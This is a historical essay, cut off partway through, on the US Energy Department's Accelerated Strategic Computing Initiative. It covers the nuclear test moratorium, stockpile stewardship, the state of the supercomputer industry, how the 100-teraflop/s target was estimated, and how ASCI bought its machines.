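# What the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative did to the supercomputing industry

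## What was ASCI, and why was it created?

The Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI) was a US Department of Energy programme that began in 1995 and gave the country's three nuclear weapons laboratories far more computing power than they had ever had. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design the nuclear parts of American weapons, and Sandia is responsible for the rest, including firing systems and parachutes. Until 1992 the laboratories settled doubts about a weapon by exploding one underground. ASCI was meant to let them do so by simulation instead. Over the first ten years the department bought a series of computers that ranked among the fastest in the world, and spent several times as much on the software and other technology needed to use them. The programme was renamed Advanced Simulation and Computing in 2000 but kept the acronym ASCI until fiscal 2005 began in late 2004.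 It continues today as ASC.

### How the tests ended

The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests between July 1945 and September 1992. Weapons designers used computers almost from the start, and ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, ran calculations for the hydrogen bomb. But designers did not have to rely on calculations alone, because the final arbiter was usually a test or a series of tests, according to the General Accounting Office report *DOE Needs to Improve Oversight of the $5 Billion Strategic Computing Initiative* (1999).

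The office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed ASCI for a House subcommittee and asked why the laboratories would need computers thousands of times faster than the ones on which they had designed the same weapons. It gave four reasons why the slower machines had been enough. Designers made the key components so symmetrical that a one- or two-dimensional model could represent the whole. They could leave out some of the physics. Tests resolved the remaining uncertainties. And new, tested weapons replaced old ones before the old ones reached the end of their design life. Without tests, the laboratories would have to keep weapons longer than planned, and because parts may age asymmetrically, one- and two-dimensional models would no longer be enough.

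Congress ended nuclear testing against the president's wishes. On 3 August 1992 the Senate voted 68 to 26 to suspend tests for nine months and stop them altogether after 1996, defying President George H. W. Bush, according to the Los Angeles Times article *9-Month Halt of Nuclear Tests Voted by Senate*. Between the pause and the final stop, the laboratories could have carried out up to 15 more tests, for safety and reliability only, according to the League of Conservation Voters' summary, *Nuclear Testing Ban*. Bush signed the measure on 2 October as part of that year's energy and water spending bill. In his *Statement on Signing the Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act, 1993* (1992), he called the provision "highly objectionable" and promised to work for a new law that would allow a modest number of tests.

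*Delivering Insight* (Larzelere, 2009), the programme's official history and the fullest account of ASCI, wrongly says that Bush instituted the moratorium on nuclear testing himself. The error matters little to the history of the computers, but it is a reason to check the book against a second source wherever one exists.

Bush's successor, Bill Clinton, extended the pause in July 1993, and the 15 permitted tests never took place. At first the laboratories could not be certain that testing was over. In 1993 the White House committed to a worldwide test ban by 1996, but it also told the Energy Department to be ready to test again in 1994. The uncertainty ended on 11 August 1995, when Clinton announced that the United States would support a treaty forbidding nuclear explosions of any size. He signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in September 1996. The Senate declined to ratify it in 1999,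 but the moratorium continued.

### Stockpile stewardship

Victor Reis, an engineer and former director of the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), had to find a substitute for testing. In August 1993 he became assistant secretary of energy for defense programs, which put him in charge of the whole weapons complex. Hazel O'Leary, the energy secretary, had told him to shrink it in an orderly way. He told Spivey (2020), in *The architect of stockpile stewardship*, that he also knew the president wanted a test ban, which the laboratories had traditionally opposed.

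Reis asked each laboratory for two senior people and met them away from their offices. The group's plan became known as science-based stockpile stewardship, and it had three parts. The first was experimental. The laboratories would get new facilities, including a very large laser at Livermore and an X-ray machine at Los Alamos that photographs mock weapon parts as they implode, and would run experiments with plutonium in quantities too small to sustain a chain reaction. The second part was closer surveillance of the stored weapons, to catch changes as they aged. The third part, which became ASCI, was computer simulation to tie the results together.

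The planners estimated that this work would cost $4 billion to $5 billion a year for ten years, about what the testing programme had cost, according to *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship* (Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl, 2016).

Reis also wanted to protect the laboratories. "The first thing I had to do was to save the Laboratories," he told Larzelere in 2005, adding that the test ban supplied the reason for doing so. Congress had a similar aim, and the defence act for 1994 instructed the department to preserve the nation's "core intellectual and technical competencies" in nuclear weapons. The technical need for a substitute for testing and the survival of the laboratories were therefore both reasons for the programme from the beginning. That makes it hard to tell which of them lay behind what Reis and the laboratories later said about how much computing they needed.

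Many people doubted the plan. Reis told Spivey that Defense Department officials had objected that they always tested their aircraft before flying them. He suggested that General John Shalikashvili, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, ask the laboratory directors directly whether they could maintain the stockpile without testing. Shalikashvili did, and said that someone should ask them every year. This became the annual assessment, in which the laboratories report on the condition of the weapons and must say if they think testing needs to resume. When Clinton announced his support for the treaty in 1995, he cited the directors' assurance that stewardship could maintain the stockpile without testing.

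The directors were less confident than that suggests. Bruce Tarter, who ran Livermore at the time, told Larzelere he had been "very skeptical" of ASCI. Doubts lasted longer outside the laboratories. Before the Senate took up the treaty in October 1999, Henry Kissinger, Brent Scowcroft and John Deutch wrote to its foreign relations committee that stewardship was not yet mature enough for anyone to judge whether it could replace testing. Reis and colleagues concede that this scepticism was arguably justified at the time.

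### Why the hurry

Scientists judge a weapon simulation by whether it reproduces the results of real tests. The laboratories had decades of test data, but interpreting it took people who had been involved in the testing, and most of them were nearing the end of their careers. Larzelere writes that the laboratories expected to lose them within ten years. Before then, the laboratories needed detailed three-dimensional programs whose results these veterans could compare with old tests, and machines fast enough to run them. They therefore had to get the machines early and develop the programs at the same time, which is why the initiative was called "Accelerated".

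The weapons were also ageing. Many had already passed their intended lifetime, and nobody understood well how decades of exposure to radioactive material would affect the parts around it.

Reis told laboratory scientists and computer companies in Santa Fe in September 1994, "We have a 10-year window." The General Accounting Office reports the same reasoning but gives the target date as 2004, while Larzelere gives 2005. Siegfried Hecker, the director of Los Alamos, testified in 1996 that the three-dimensional calculations he expected to need would take 100 years on existing machines. ASCI's planners settled on a goal of 100 teraflop/s, or 100 trillion arithmetic operations on decimal numbers per second. Livermore's best computer at the time could reach 13.7 gigaflop/s, about a seventieth of one teraflop/s.

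The retirement argument is a good one, but people sometimes use it to support more than it can. It establishes when the veterans must have something to look at, but not how fast a computer has to be, which depends on the problem and on how much detail is enough. The expectation of what ten years would achieve also proved optimistic. By Larzelere's own account, the programs, machines and supporting software were all in place by 2005, but the work of checking the results and correcting the physics "was only beginning".

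Steve Berggren, an Air Force officer on loan to the department, wrote the first plan for ASCI in July 1994. Late that year Reis put Gil Weigand in charge as the programme's first director. Weigand had worked on massively parallel computers at Sandia and had supervised high-performance computing projects at DARPA, where he and Reis met. Under him ASCI funded simulation programs, computers, and the tools people needed to program and use them, and it brought in universities and computer companies as partners. A single committee with members from all three laboratories and the department's headquarters planned the budget and direction.

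### What it cost, and who counted

Most of the detailed record comes from people with a stake in ASCI. Larzelere worked on it from its start in 1994 and later directed the Energy Department office that ran it. Livermore commissioned and paid for his history, and a board of Livermore staff reviewed several drafts. By the time it was published, he was working for the department again. His book is still indispensable, because much of the early history existed only in the memories of the several dozen insiders he interviewed. Laboratory staff wrote the department's *25 Years of Accomplishments* and acknowledge their debt to Larzelere, so the two sources are not independent. Reis was writing about his own creation, and Spivey interviewed him for Los Alamos's own magazine. The auditors had no such stake, but they used the department's financial data without independently verifying them.

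By Larzelere's figures, the Clinton administration requested $45 million for ASCI's first year, fiscal 1996, while proposing to end 130 other programmes. Congress granted $85 million after a dispute that briefly shut down the federal government. Annual funding rose to $747 million in 2001, and spending over the first decade passed $5.2 billion. He writes that about 15% of the money went to machines and over 80% supported people doing research and development.

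Figures reported by the General Accounting Office in 1999 support the share for machines. The department's forecast for fiscal years 1996 to 2004 also came to about $5.2 billion, of which $776 million, again 15%, was for computers. The share for people is harder to confirm. The auditors put $3.9 billion under "software and infrastructure", which covered data storage, networks and visualisation technology as well as the writing of simulation programs. The total reaches 80% only if all of that is counted as spending on people and the university contracts and co-ordination money are added. Larzelere's figure is probably best read as an upper limit. An outsider could hardly refine it, because the department tracked spending by laboratory and broad category and could not say what any particular project had cost.

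The auditors were also unhappy about the growth in cost estimates. In 1995 the department expected to spend $1.7 billion through fiscal 2001; by 1999 the estimate for the same years was $2.9 billion. Officials blamed the August 1995 decision to seek a complete ban, after which they planned for a 100,000-fold increase in computing capability instead of a 1,000-fold one. The auditors accepted this as part of the explanation and attributed the rest to weak cost estimating.

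### The machines

The computers that ASCI bought differ from those it turned away from mainly in how their processors and memory are arranged. A simulation of heat spreading through a block of metal, for example, divides the block into millions of small cells and repeatedly calculates each cell's temperature from those of its neighbours.

A *vector supercomputer* does this with a few expensive custom processors, each of which applies the same operation to a long list of cells in one sweep. The processors share one memory, so any of them can reach any cell. The Cray-1 of 1976, from the American company Cray Research, made this the standard design for fast scientific computing, and the three laboratories spent the 1980s adapting their programs to it.

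A *massively parallel machine* divides the block of metal among thousands of cheaper processors, each of which stores its piece in its own memory. At the edge of its piece, a processor needs temperatures stored in another processor's memory, so the program has to send them across a network. Programmers call this message passing, and the usual standard for it is MPI, the Message Passing Interface. A processor may sit idle while it waits for a message, so the speed of the whole machine depends on the network and on how evenly the programmer has divided the work.

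Several processors can also share one memory without the cost or specialised design of a vector machine. Programs are easier to write for such a unit, but the processors slow each other down if too many use the same memory. Builders of large computers therefore join many *shared-memory nodes* with a network. The number and size of the nodes can vary widely. Among early ASCI machines, Blue Mountain had 48 nodes with 128 processors in each, and Blue Pacific had 1,464 nodes with four in each. A *Linux cluster* follows the same plan with ordinary PC-type servers that run the open-source Linux operating system. One example is Lightning, which Los Alamos installed in 2003 and which had 1,408 nodes with two processors in each.

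These categories overlap. Every large ASCI machine had thousands of processors and passed messages between nodes, so all were parallel machines in the broad sense. They differed in the size of their nodes and in their mix of commodity parts, made for a mass market, and custom parts, made only for supercomputers. The first machine, ASCI Red, combined a processor that Intel sold for desktop computers with a custom network that Intel designed.

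A computer's *peak speed* is the number of processors times the most operations each could perform in a second. Red began with 9,216 processors that could each do about 200 million, which gives 1.8 teraflop/s. No real program reaches the peak, because processors spend time waiting for data. *Delivered speed* is the speed a program actually reaches, and it varies from one program to the next. It is commonly measured with Linpack, a test that solves a dense system of linear equations. The Top500, a list of the world's fastest computers published twice a year since 1993, ranks machines by their Linpack speed. Red delivered 1.338 teraflop/s on Linpack in June 1997, about three quarters of its peak.

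Linpack uses data in an orderly way, so a machine can run much more slowly on programs that fetch data unpredictably. Even an accurate measurement can mislead if the test is easy. The General Accounting Office found that the department had announced a world record for sustained speed at Los Alamos without mentioning that the test was substantially easier than the one in the contract. On the contract's test, the machine would have reached half the announced speed.

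The table gives peak speeds, mostly as Larzelere lists them for 2005. The year is that of installation.

| Machine | Year | Laboratory | Builder | Peak speed (teraflop/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1997 | Sandia | Intel | 1.8 (3.2 after a 1999 upgrade) |
| Blue Mountain | 1998 | Los Alamos | Silicon Graphics (SGI) | 3.1 |
| Blue Pacific | 1999 | Livermore | IBM | 3.8 |
| White | 2000 | Livermore | IBM | 12.2 |
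| Q | 2002 | Los Alamos | Compaq, later part of Hewlett-Packard | 20.5 |
| Red Storm | 2005 | Sandia | Cray Inc. | 43.5 |
| Purple | 2005 | Livermore | IBM | 92.8 |
| BlueGene/L | 2005 | Livermore | IBM | 367 |

Purple's peak fell a little short of 100 teraflop/s, although official accounts usually describe it as the 100-teraflop/s machine that met ASCI's original goal. BlueGene/L, which the department commissioned at Livermore in the same month, October 2005, had a peak more than three times that goal. It used 131,072 low-power processors, compared with Purple's 12,288 larger ones.

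## What state was the supercomputer industry in when ASCI began?

ASCI's planners needed computers far faster than anything on sale, and they wanted American companies to build them. By 1994 few of the companies that specialised in supercomputers were doing well. They had always depended on government buyers, who had less to spend after the Cold War, and cheap microprocessors were making their custom processors look like a poor investment.

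### A business built on government orders

The weapons laboratories had bought early copies of new supercomputers for decades. Their parent agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, contracted with IBM for Stretch and with Sperry Rand for LARC, two machines of the early 1960s designed to outperform anything commercially available by a factor of ten. According to *Getting Up to Speed* (2005), a National Research Council study of American supercomputing, few customers outside government bought one, but both companies reused the technology in their commercial computers. Cray Research later shipped its first Cray-1 to Los Alamos.

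The laboratories bought supercomputers early, but this gave them limited influence over design. In *The Influence of the Los Alamos and Livermore National Laboratories*, Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, concluded that they did much to establish the meaning of "supercomputer" as whatever machines do arithmetic on decimal numbers fastest at a given time, but had much less effect on the machines' internal design. He also suggested, more tentatively, that weapons calculations inclined the laboratories towards gradual improvements to conventional computers and away from radically parallel ones. In Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *50 Years of Computation* (2002), a staff member recalls that the laboratory depended on a single supplier up to and including the Crays.

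Few machines were sold in the resulting market. Control Data and then Cray Research dominated it from the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, and they typically made well under 100 copies of a model. The General Accounting Office (GAO) reported in *High-Performance Computing* (1991) that oil, car, aerospace, chemical and drug companies were using supercomputers to design products and simulate tests. In 1993 industry had about 30% of the machines on the Top500 list. But a computer designed for weapons laboratories did not necessarily suit a car maker, and supercomputer makers had no large commercial business to make up for shrinking defence orders.

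Reis made this point to the computer companies at the Santa Fe workshop in September 1994, warning that without action the country would be "out of the supercomputing business". He was promoting a new programme, so he had a reason to make the situation sound bad. But the laboratories' budgets were being squeezed, and Japanese competition made the situation worse. Between 1986 and 1992 Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC increased their share of the world's installed vector supercomputers from just over 20% to just over 40%. In 1994 Japanese companies made 12 of the world's 20 fastest computers, and American companies made the other eight, down from about 17 a year earlier. A few orders can change a list of 20 machines a lot, but the vector figures moved in the same direction over six years.

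### How big was the market?

Good sales figures for the early 1990s are scarce. The National Research Council, drawing on work by the economist Kenneth Flamm, used the combined Linpack speed of each company's machines on the Top500 as a stand-in for revenue. On that measure, Cray Research had about a third of the world market in 1993. Intel, Thinking Machines, Hewlett-Packard and Kendall Square Research together had about 40%, and the three Japanese vector companies had 22%. Cray's share of revenue was probably larger than a third, since the council also warned that custom machines cost much more than commodity ones for the same Linpack speed.

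Thinking Machines, a Massachusetts company founded in 1983, led the market for parallel supercomputers in 1990 with sales of about $65 million, according to *The Rise and Fall of Thinking Machines* (1995). The market analyst Gary Smaby put worldwide sales of high-performance computers for science and engineering at $2.18 billion for 1997, when ASCI had already placed its first large orders. He counted companies such as Sun and Digital, which mainly sold smaller machines.

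The Energy Department planned to spend $776 million on ASCI computers over nine years, or about $86 million a year. That was only 4% of Smaby's 1997 market, but more than the leading parallel company's total sales in 1990. A single ASCI contract could therefore matter a great deal to a specialist company.

### The killer micros

Eugene Brooks, a computer scientist at Livermore, argued in 1989 that custom processors were finished. Microprocessors had already overtaken supercomputers on *scalar* programs, which handle numbers one at a time, and he expected them to do the same on vector programs within a few years. He predicted that future supercomputers would consist of hundreds or thousands of commodity microprocessors, and that manufacturers would have little left to design except the network joining them and some of the disk system. He called this the "attack of the killer micros".

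The argument was mostly economic. A company that sold microprocessors for desktop computers could spread their development cost over an enormous number of chips, while a supercomputer company had to recover the cost of its processor from a few hundred machines at best. Even if its current processor was faster, the supercomputer company could not afford to keep improving it at the same pace.

Brooks's critics had good technical objections. In *Attack of Killer Micros*, an online discussion of Brooks's claims, McCalpin (1989) replied that some of his programs ran more than 100 times faster on a vector supercomputer, the ETA-10G, than on one of the best microprocessors. A calculation that took hundreds of hours on the ETA would have taken the microprocessor over a year. He thought the real obstacle was memory bandwidth. A vector unit that finishes one operation per clock cycle has to read two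 8-byte numbers and write one back, which moves 24 bytes to or from memory each cycle. Ordinary programs could not use that much bandwidth, and chip makers had a financial incentive to leave it out. McCalpin also doubted that programmers would soon be able to make good use of a thousand processors. Robert Colwell, an engineer at the small computer company Multiflow, added that a supercomputer's cost came largely from its memory system, not its scalar speed.

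These objections held up, although Control Data had shut down its ETA subsidiary that same year and Multiflow failed soon afterwards. Fifteen years later, the National Research Council estimated that Linpack exaggerated the real performance of commodity machines, relative to custom ones, by at least a factor of two. Commodity machines won because they were cheap enough that most customers put up with their slow memory. A few customers, including some in the weapons laboratories, could not because their programs were unusually demanding.

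Brooks led a project that Livermore had started in 1989 to test parallel machines. In its 1991 report, which took his slogan as its title, he predicted that the parallel computers of 1992 and 1993 would be over 80 times faster than a conventional supercomputer on scalar work and four to eight times faster on vector work. Livermore would either be doing its production computing on them by the end of 1993, he wrote, or "we will not be supercomputing". The shift came, but later than he predicted. Livermore tried machines from BBN and from the British company Meiko, and Larzelere describes both as partial successes. In November 1994 the laboratory's fastest computer was still a Cray, ranked 41st in the world.

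### DARPA's bet on parallel machines

DARPA had been paying companies to build parallel computers since the 1980s. Its Strategic Computing Initiative, a response to two Japanese government programmes in advanced computing, spent more than $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. That total also covered artificial intelligence, electronics and military prototypes, and no breakdown exists. DARPA's managers reasoned that Japan had caught up in making fast components, so the United States could not regain a lead through faster components alone. They funded new designs in which many processors shared the work. From the late 1980s DARPA increasingly backed machines that used commercially available processors, including the CM-5 from Thinking Machines, Intel's Paragon and Cray Research's T3D.

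By 1993 DARPA had a $275 million budget for high-performance computing, the largest share of an $800 million federal effort, and a goal of increasing useful computing power a thousandfold by 1996. GAO's *High Performance Computing* (1993) doubted that the agency would meet this goal and concluded that work on system software, the programs that make a computer usable by other programs, had fallen behind work on hardware. Without good system software, a parallel machine with a high peak speed has a low delivered speed, so making the added power useful was the hard part of the goal. The audit also found that DARPA had favoured two contractors without justification when it placed machines at research sites, and that it had not given researchers data on how the machines performed. The audit's summary does not name the contractors. Thinking Machines and Intel were the largest makers of parallel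 computers at the time, and DARPA had supported both.

Critics of DARPA point to the companies that failed. The National Research Council reprinted a list of more than 40 failed ventures in the field, many of them inspired by the initiative. The council defended the agency, arguing that engineers had learned from the failures how much depends on fast processors and fast networks, and that other American companies had hired the people who knew this. It also argued that commodity machines shifted competition with Japan to areas where American companies were stronger.

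That defence is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can know how the industry would have developed without the money. The council itself knew of no objective assessment of the initiative as a whole. Companies had also failed in this business without DARPA's intervention. Sperry Rand left before IBM, which left in the mid-1970s, and Control Data left in 1989.

### The nine companies at Santa Fe

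Nine companies presented papers at the September 1994 workshop.

| Company | What it sold | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | Massively parallel machines | Had filed for bankruptcy in August 1994; survived as a software company |
| Cray Computer | Vector machines by Seymour Cray, who had left Cray Research | Filed for bankruptcy in March 1995 |
| Convex | Smaller, cheaper vector machines | Agreed in September 1995 to a takeover by Hewlett-Packard |
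| Cray Research | Vector machines and the parallel T3D | Silicon Graphics bought it in February 1996 |
| nCUBE | Massively parallel machines | Moved into video servers |
| Meiko | Massively parallel machines | Passed its technology to a joint venture, Quadrics, in 1996 |
| Cambridge Parallel Processing | Specialised parallel machines | Continued on a small scale |
| Intel's supercomputer division | Massively parallel machines | Built ASCI Red; Intel then left the business |
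| IBM | Computers of most kinds, including the parallel SP-2 | Stayed, and built several ASCI machines |

Larzelere writes in one chapter that by March 1995 "virtually all" nine companies had gone out of business, were in financial trouble or earned most of their revenue from other products. In another, he writes that four of the nine declared bankruptcy or left the supercomputer business within a year of the workshop. The two statements are compatible because the first is very broad. IBM and Intel meet its criteria just by having much larger businesses outside supercomputing.

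Larzelere's count of four is harder to reproduce. Thinking Machines and Cray Computer clearly belong in it, although Thinking Machines was already bankrupt when its representatives came to Santa Fe. He does not name the other two there. The best candidates are nCUBE, which moved into video, and Convex, which gave up its independence almost exactly a year after the workshop. Including Convex is generous, since Hewlett-Packard kept it going and the National Research Council later named the combined business among the most successful in the field. By a stricter count, two companies had gone bankrupt by March 1995, and larger companies had taken over, or agreed to take over, two others by February 1996.

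The workshop also made the industry look weaker than it was. The National Research Council names five companies that entered high-performance computing in the 1990s and ended up with most of the market by number of machines: IBM, Silicon Graphics, Sun, Digital and Convex under Hewlett-Packard. Only IBM and Convex presented at Santa Fe. The other three sold workstations and servers in large numbers and were expanding from those into supercomputers. The trouble that worried Reis was mostly among specialist supercomputer makers, which companies like these were replacing.

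### A change already under way

When ASCI began, the move to parallel machines with commodity processors was several years old. Geoffrey Fox, who ran a parallel computing programme at the California Institute of Technology, gave a talk in March 1989 titled *1989 — The First Year of the Parallel Supercomputer*. Three weapons scientists at Los Alamos reported in 1990 that a Thinking Machines CM-2 had proved valuable on an important weapons problem, and they expected its successor to make three-dimensional calculations more routine. Sandia had been running real problems on machines from nCUBE and Intel.

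Commercial demand also favoured large companies that used parts from their mainstream products. *The marketplace for high performance computers* (1999), by Erich Strohmaier and co-authors who include compilers of the Top500, reports that companies had begun using parallel machines for databases. These buyers cared about price, reliability and whether the manufacturer would still exist in a few years.

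It is less certain how far the change had gone by 1995. The National Research Council writes in one place that machines with commodity processors and custom networks rapidly replaced fully custom machines in the early 1990s, and in another that they replaced many of these in the late 1990s. The replacement most likely began before ASCI and continued during it. Clusters that also used commodity networks came later, and the first one appeared on the Top500 in 1997.

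The laboratories were already running massively parallel machines with commercially available processors a year before Congress first funded ASCI. Two of them, Sandia's Intel Paragon and a Thinking Machines computer at Los Alamos, were the second- and third-fastest computers in the world in November 1994.

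## How did ASCI set its target and buy machines that did not exist?

By the end of 1994 the laboratories had tried massively parallel machines and wanted much bigger ones. They had to decide how fast the new machines should be and get companies to quote prices for computers that nobody had designed. The speed target came from a calculation that fits on one page, but the purchasing method took longer to work out. Most of the detail about purchasing comes from Livermore, whose staff negotiated several of the contracts, so the buyer's side is better documented than the suppliers'.

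### The one-page calculation

Randy Christensen and Charlie McMillan, two Livermore scientists, made the estimate in 1994. They based it on the "boost" of a weapon's primary. The primary is the first of the weapon's two stages, and boosting means that a little fusion fuel inside it releases neutrons that make its fission far more efficient. Larzelere reprints their reasoning:

1. A two-dimensional simulation of boost with enough detail took 500 hours on a Cray Y-MP, a vector supercomputer.
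2. A three-dimensional simulation would take about 1,000 times as long, or 500,000 hours.
3. Existing programs contained factors that designers had adjusted to match nuclear tests. Replacing these with better physics would multiply the time by about 100, to 50 million hours.
4. A designer could reasonably wait 100 hours, or about four days, and still remember what the calculation was for. Finishing 50 million hours of work in 100 hours would take 500,000 Crays.
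5. Each Cray had a peak speed of 333 megaflop/s, or a third of a gigaflop/s, so 500,000 of them come to about 167 teraflop/s.

The last figure is the peak of a single Y-MP processor, so "Cray" here means one processor. ASCI's planners expected more efficient programming to eliminate some of the work, and they set the goal at 100 teraflop/s.

The multipliers for three dimensions and for better physics account for most of the result, and both are round numbers. The first is roughly justified because a two-dimensional program follows one slice through the weapon, while a three-dimensional program might need a thousand. The second was closer to a guess, because nobody had yet written the improved physics or could measure how much computing it would need. The table shows the result, in teraflop/s, if either multiplier was wrong by a factor of three.

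| | Better physics × 33 | Better physics × 100 | Better physics × 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three dimensions × 333 | 19 | 56 | 167 |
| Three dimensions × 1,000 | 56 | 167 | 500 |
| Three dimensions × 3,000 | 167 | 500 | 1,500 |

At the low end, Los Alamos's Q would have met the need in 2002. At the high end, even BlueGene/L would have had only a quarter of the necessary speed in 2005. If designers had been willing to wait a month instead of 100 hours, the same arithmetic would have given a requirement of 23 teraflop/s. Christensen and McMillan wrote that further research would probably raise the requirement in some ways and lower it in others, and added, "Hopefully they will balance each other out."

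They also used peak speed to convert Crays to teraflop/s. The laboratories' programs were tuned for Crays, so a parallel machine was likely to reach a smaller share of its peak speed on them. Blue Pacific, with a peak of 3.9 teraflop/s, reached a little over 1.2 on a test program that simulates fluid flow. A parallel machine with a peak of 100 teraflop/s would therefore probably have done less work than the Crays it was meant to equal. Larzelere blurs this distinction later in the same chapter by writing that the two scientists had called for 100 teraflop/s of sustained speed, a much harder target that Purple did not meet.

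Larzelere also writes that 100 teraflop/s was the threshold above which scientists could tell whether an odd result came from errors in solving the equations or from physics they had left out. The published calculation does not establish this, since its first step assumes "sufficient resolution". It is also hard to see why there should be a sharp threshold. In a typical three-dimensional simulation, halving the width of the cells gives eight times as many cells and requires time steps half as long, so the work rises sixteenfold. A computer three times faster can therefore use cells only about a quarter narrower in the same running time, and there is no obvious point at which the errors stop mattering.

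Later experience supports the 1994 estimate as a reasonable guess at what it would take to begin three-dimensional simulation. In *Reflections on Notable Events in High Performance Computing at LLNL Since 1995*, McCoy, Clouse and Neely, who each ran Livermore's part of the programme at different times, describe 100 teraflop/s as enough for an "entry-level" three-dimensional simulation. They write that weapons scientists who used Purple concluded that they needed substantially finer detail. Routine three-dimensional simulation for design and assessment came about 15 years later, and Livermore first demonstrated it around 2019 on Sierra, a machine more than 1,000 times faster than Purple.

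The people who made the estimate had a stake in it. In late 1992 Christensen had urged Livermore's managers to create a "Numerical Test Site", whose initials deliberately matched those of the Nevada Test Site, and had told them they had little time to get the money. Los Alamos and Sandia later confirmed the estimate independently, according to Larzelere, but they also stood to receive the machines.

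### The "Curve"

The goal was about 7,300 times the 13.7 gigaflop/s that Livermore's best computer reached on Linpack in November 1994. ASCI's planners compared this increase with Moore's law. Gordon Moore of Intel observed in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling at regular intervals, but the law is most often stated as a doubling of performance at a given cost about every 18 months. At that rate, Livermore's best performance would have risen about 100 times in ten years, to 1.4 teraflop/s. A graph in a 1995 draft of ASCI's programme plan compared the planned machines with this "Status Quo". Staff called the graph the "Curve", and it kept appearing in plans and presentations.

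The case for an accelerated programme was easy to see in the graph, but the size of the gap depended considerably on the starting point.

| Starting point in 1994 | Speed (gigaflop/s) | Increase needed | Doubling time needed over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Livermore's Cray, on Linpack | 13.7 | 7,300 times | 9 months |
| Livermore's Meiko, at peak | 40.3 | 2,500 times | 11 months |
| Sandia's Intel Paragon, on Linpack | 143.4 | 700 times | 13 months |

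McCoy and colleagues write that ASCI aimed to accelerate computing "by twice" beyond Moore's law. That fits the first row, where speed has to double every nine months instead of every 18. But Livermore had fallen behind, and Sandia already had a machine ten times faster. For the three laboratories together, the increase needed was closer to 700 times. The increase could also look larger depending on the machine used for comparison. *Computer Simulations in Support of National Security* (1998), an article in Livermore's magazine *Science & Technology Review*, put the goal at 100,000 times the power weapons scientists were then using, taking a Cray J-90 as the example.

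Moore's law describes chips, and ASCI got ahead of it mainly by putting thousands of processors in one machine. Most of the gain came with the first purchase, Red, which was about 130 times faster than Livermore's Cray and 13 times faster than Sandia's Paragon. The 1998 plan ran from 1.8 teraflop/s in 1996 through steps of about 3, 10 and 30 to 100 in 2004, a 56-fold increase in eight years, or a doubling every 16 or 17 months. A buyer with a constant budget would have done nearly as well over those years by waiting for better chips.

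### Asking for a machine nobody could sell

ASCI bought Red on fairly strict terms. Ed Barsis, who ran computing at Sandia, proposed a machine that would exceed one teraflop/s on Linpack by the end of 1996. At the time of his proposal, the fastest computer in the world ran at 0.17. The laboratories invited bids on 4 April 1995, gave companies 30 days to reply, and chose Intel in June. Congress had not yet funded ASCI, so the department started the purchase with $15 million from a budget for sharing technology with industry. Barsis told Larzelere that Intel had to keep supplying hardware until the machine met its specification.

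Terms like these are harder for a company to accept when the machine is three or four years away, as most of the later ones were. In February 1996, the laboratories issued a different kind of request for the next purchase, known as Blue. It asked for a peak of 3 teraflop/s and for 1 teraflop/s on a fluid-flow program, which resembled weapons work more closely than Linpack did. Some requirements were mandatory, and the rest were targets that companies could trade against one another. The evaluators judged each proposal on how well it met the targets as a whole.

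For each floating-point operation per second (flop/s) of the machine's speed, the request gave a range for memory, disk storage and data transfer rates. The request for Purple, six years later, set minimums of about the same size.

| For each flop/s of processor speed | Blue request (1996) | Purple request (2002) |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 0.5 to 1 byte | at least 0.5 byte |
| Disk storage | 10 to 100 bytes | at least 20 bytes |
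| Data between processor and memory | 1 to 3 bytes per second | at least 1 byte per second |
| Data across the network between nodes | 0.0125 to 0.125 bytes per second | at least 0.1 byte per second |

The ratios protected the laboratories from buying a machine with a high peak speed but too little memory or network capacity to use it. Within the ranges, a company could decide where to spend. Suppliers had little reason to go far above the minimum, and IBM did not. Blue Pacific had about 0.67 bytes of memory and 16 bytes of disk for each flop/s, and Purple had 0.54 and 22. By leaving vector machines, the laboratories had also given up a lot of bandwidth between processor and memory. A vector unit can need 24 bytes for each operation, and ASCI asked for one to three.

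The laboratories also required the winner of the Blue contract to deliver the machine in instalments, supplying a small system at once, upgrading it partway through, and delivering the full machine about two years after the first. IBM's first system reached Livermore on 20 September 1996, about six weeks after IBM signed the contract. It had 512 processors and a peak speed of 136 gigaflop/s, and it was running calculations within two weeks. In March 1998 IBM replaced the system's single-processor nodes with four-processor nodes. Delivery in stages let programmers adapt their work to the new design while IBM was still developing the final machine, and it let the laboratory see problems early.

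ASCI's planners also hedged by buying more than one design. In March 1995 computing managers from the three laboratories met at Livermore and sketched two designs on a whiteboard. One was a massively parallel machine of the kind Sandia wanted. The other was a cluster of shared-memory nodes, which Los Alamos and Livermore thought companies would find easier to sell to other customers. The designs became known as Red and Blue, after the colours of the markers. The budget covered only one, and Weigand promised to find the money for the other. In 1996 the planners had money for one Blue machine, but they liked the proposals from IBM and Silicon Graphics and bought both. Buying two designs was expensive, but it was good insurance because nobody knew which would work at that scale.

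David Nowak, a weapons designer who led ASCI at Livermore, also asked IBM to include in the Blue contract an option for a follow-on machine of about 10 teraflop/s. Livermore used the option to buy White without another competition. This saved time and spared the department an argument about which laboratory should get the machine, but it also prevented other companies from bidding.

### PathForward

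Ranges and instalments help only if somebody is developing the parts. Companies were already improving processors for the mass market, but hardly anyone outside the laboratories needed a network that could connect 10,000 of them. ASCI set up PathForward to fund that kind of development separately from any machine purchase.

In late 1997 a team from the three laboratories and the department's headquarters compared what industry was likely to have on sale with what ASCI's planned machines would need, and when. Technologies that looked likely to fall short became candidates for funding. McCoy and colleagues quote the programme's test, which was that a technology was either missing from manufacturers' business plans or would not be ready at the scale or by the date ASCI required. The laboratories proposed more ideas than they could afford and argued until all or most of them could accept a list.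 The biggest gaps were in the networks between processors, in operating systems that run across many nodes, and in tools for writing programs that use thousands of processors.

The department announced the first contracts on 3 February 1998. They were worth more than $50 million over four years and went to four companies, all for work on networks:

- Digital Equipment was to connect 256 of its shared-memory servers and demonstrate the result.
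- IBM was to develop switches for systems of up to 100 teraflop/s.
- Silicon Graphics was to develop faster signalling for future switches and cables.
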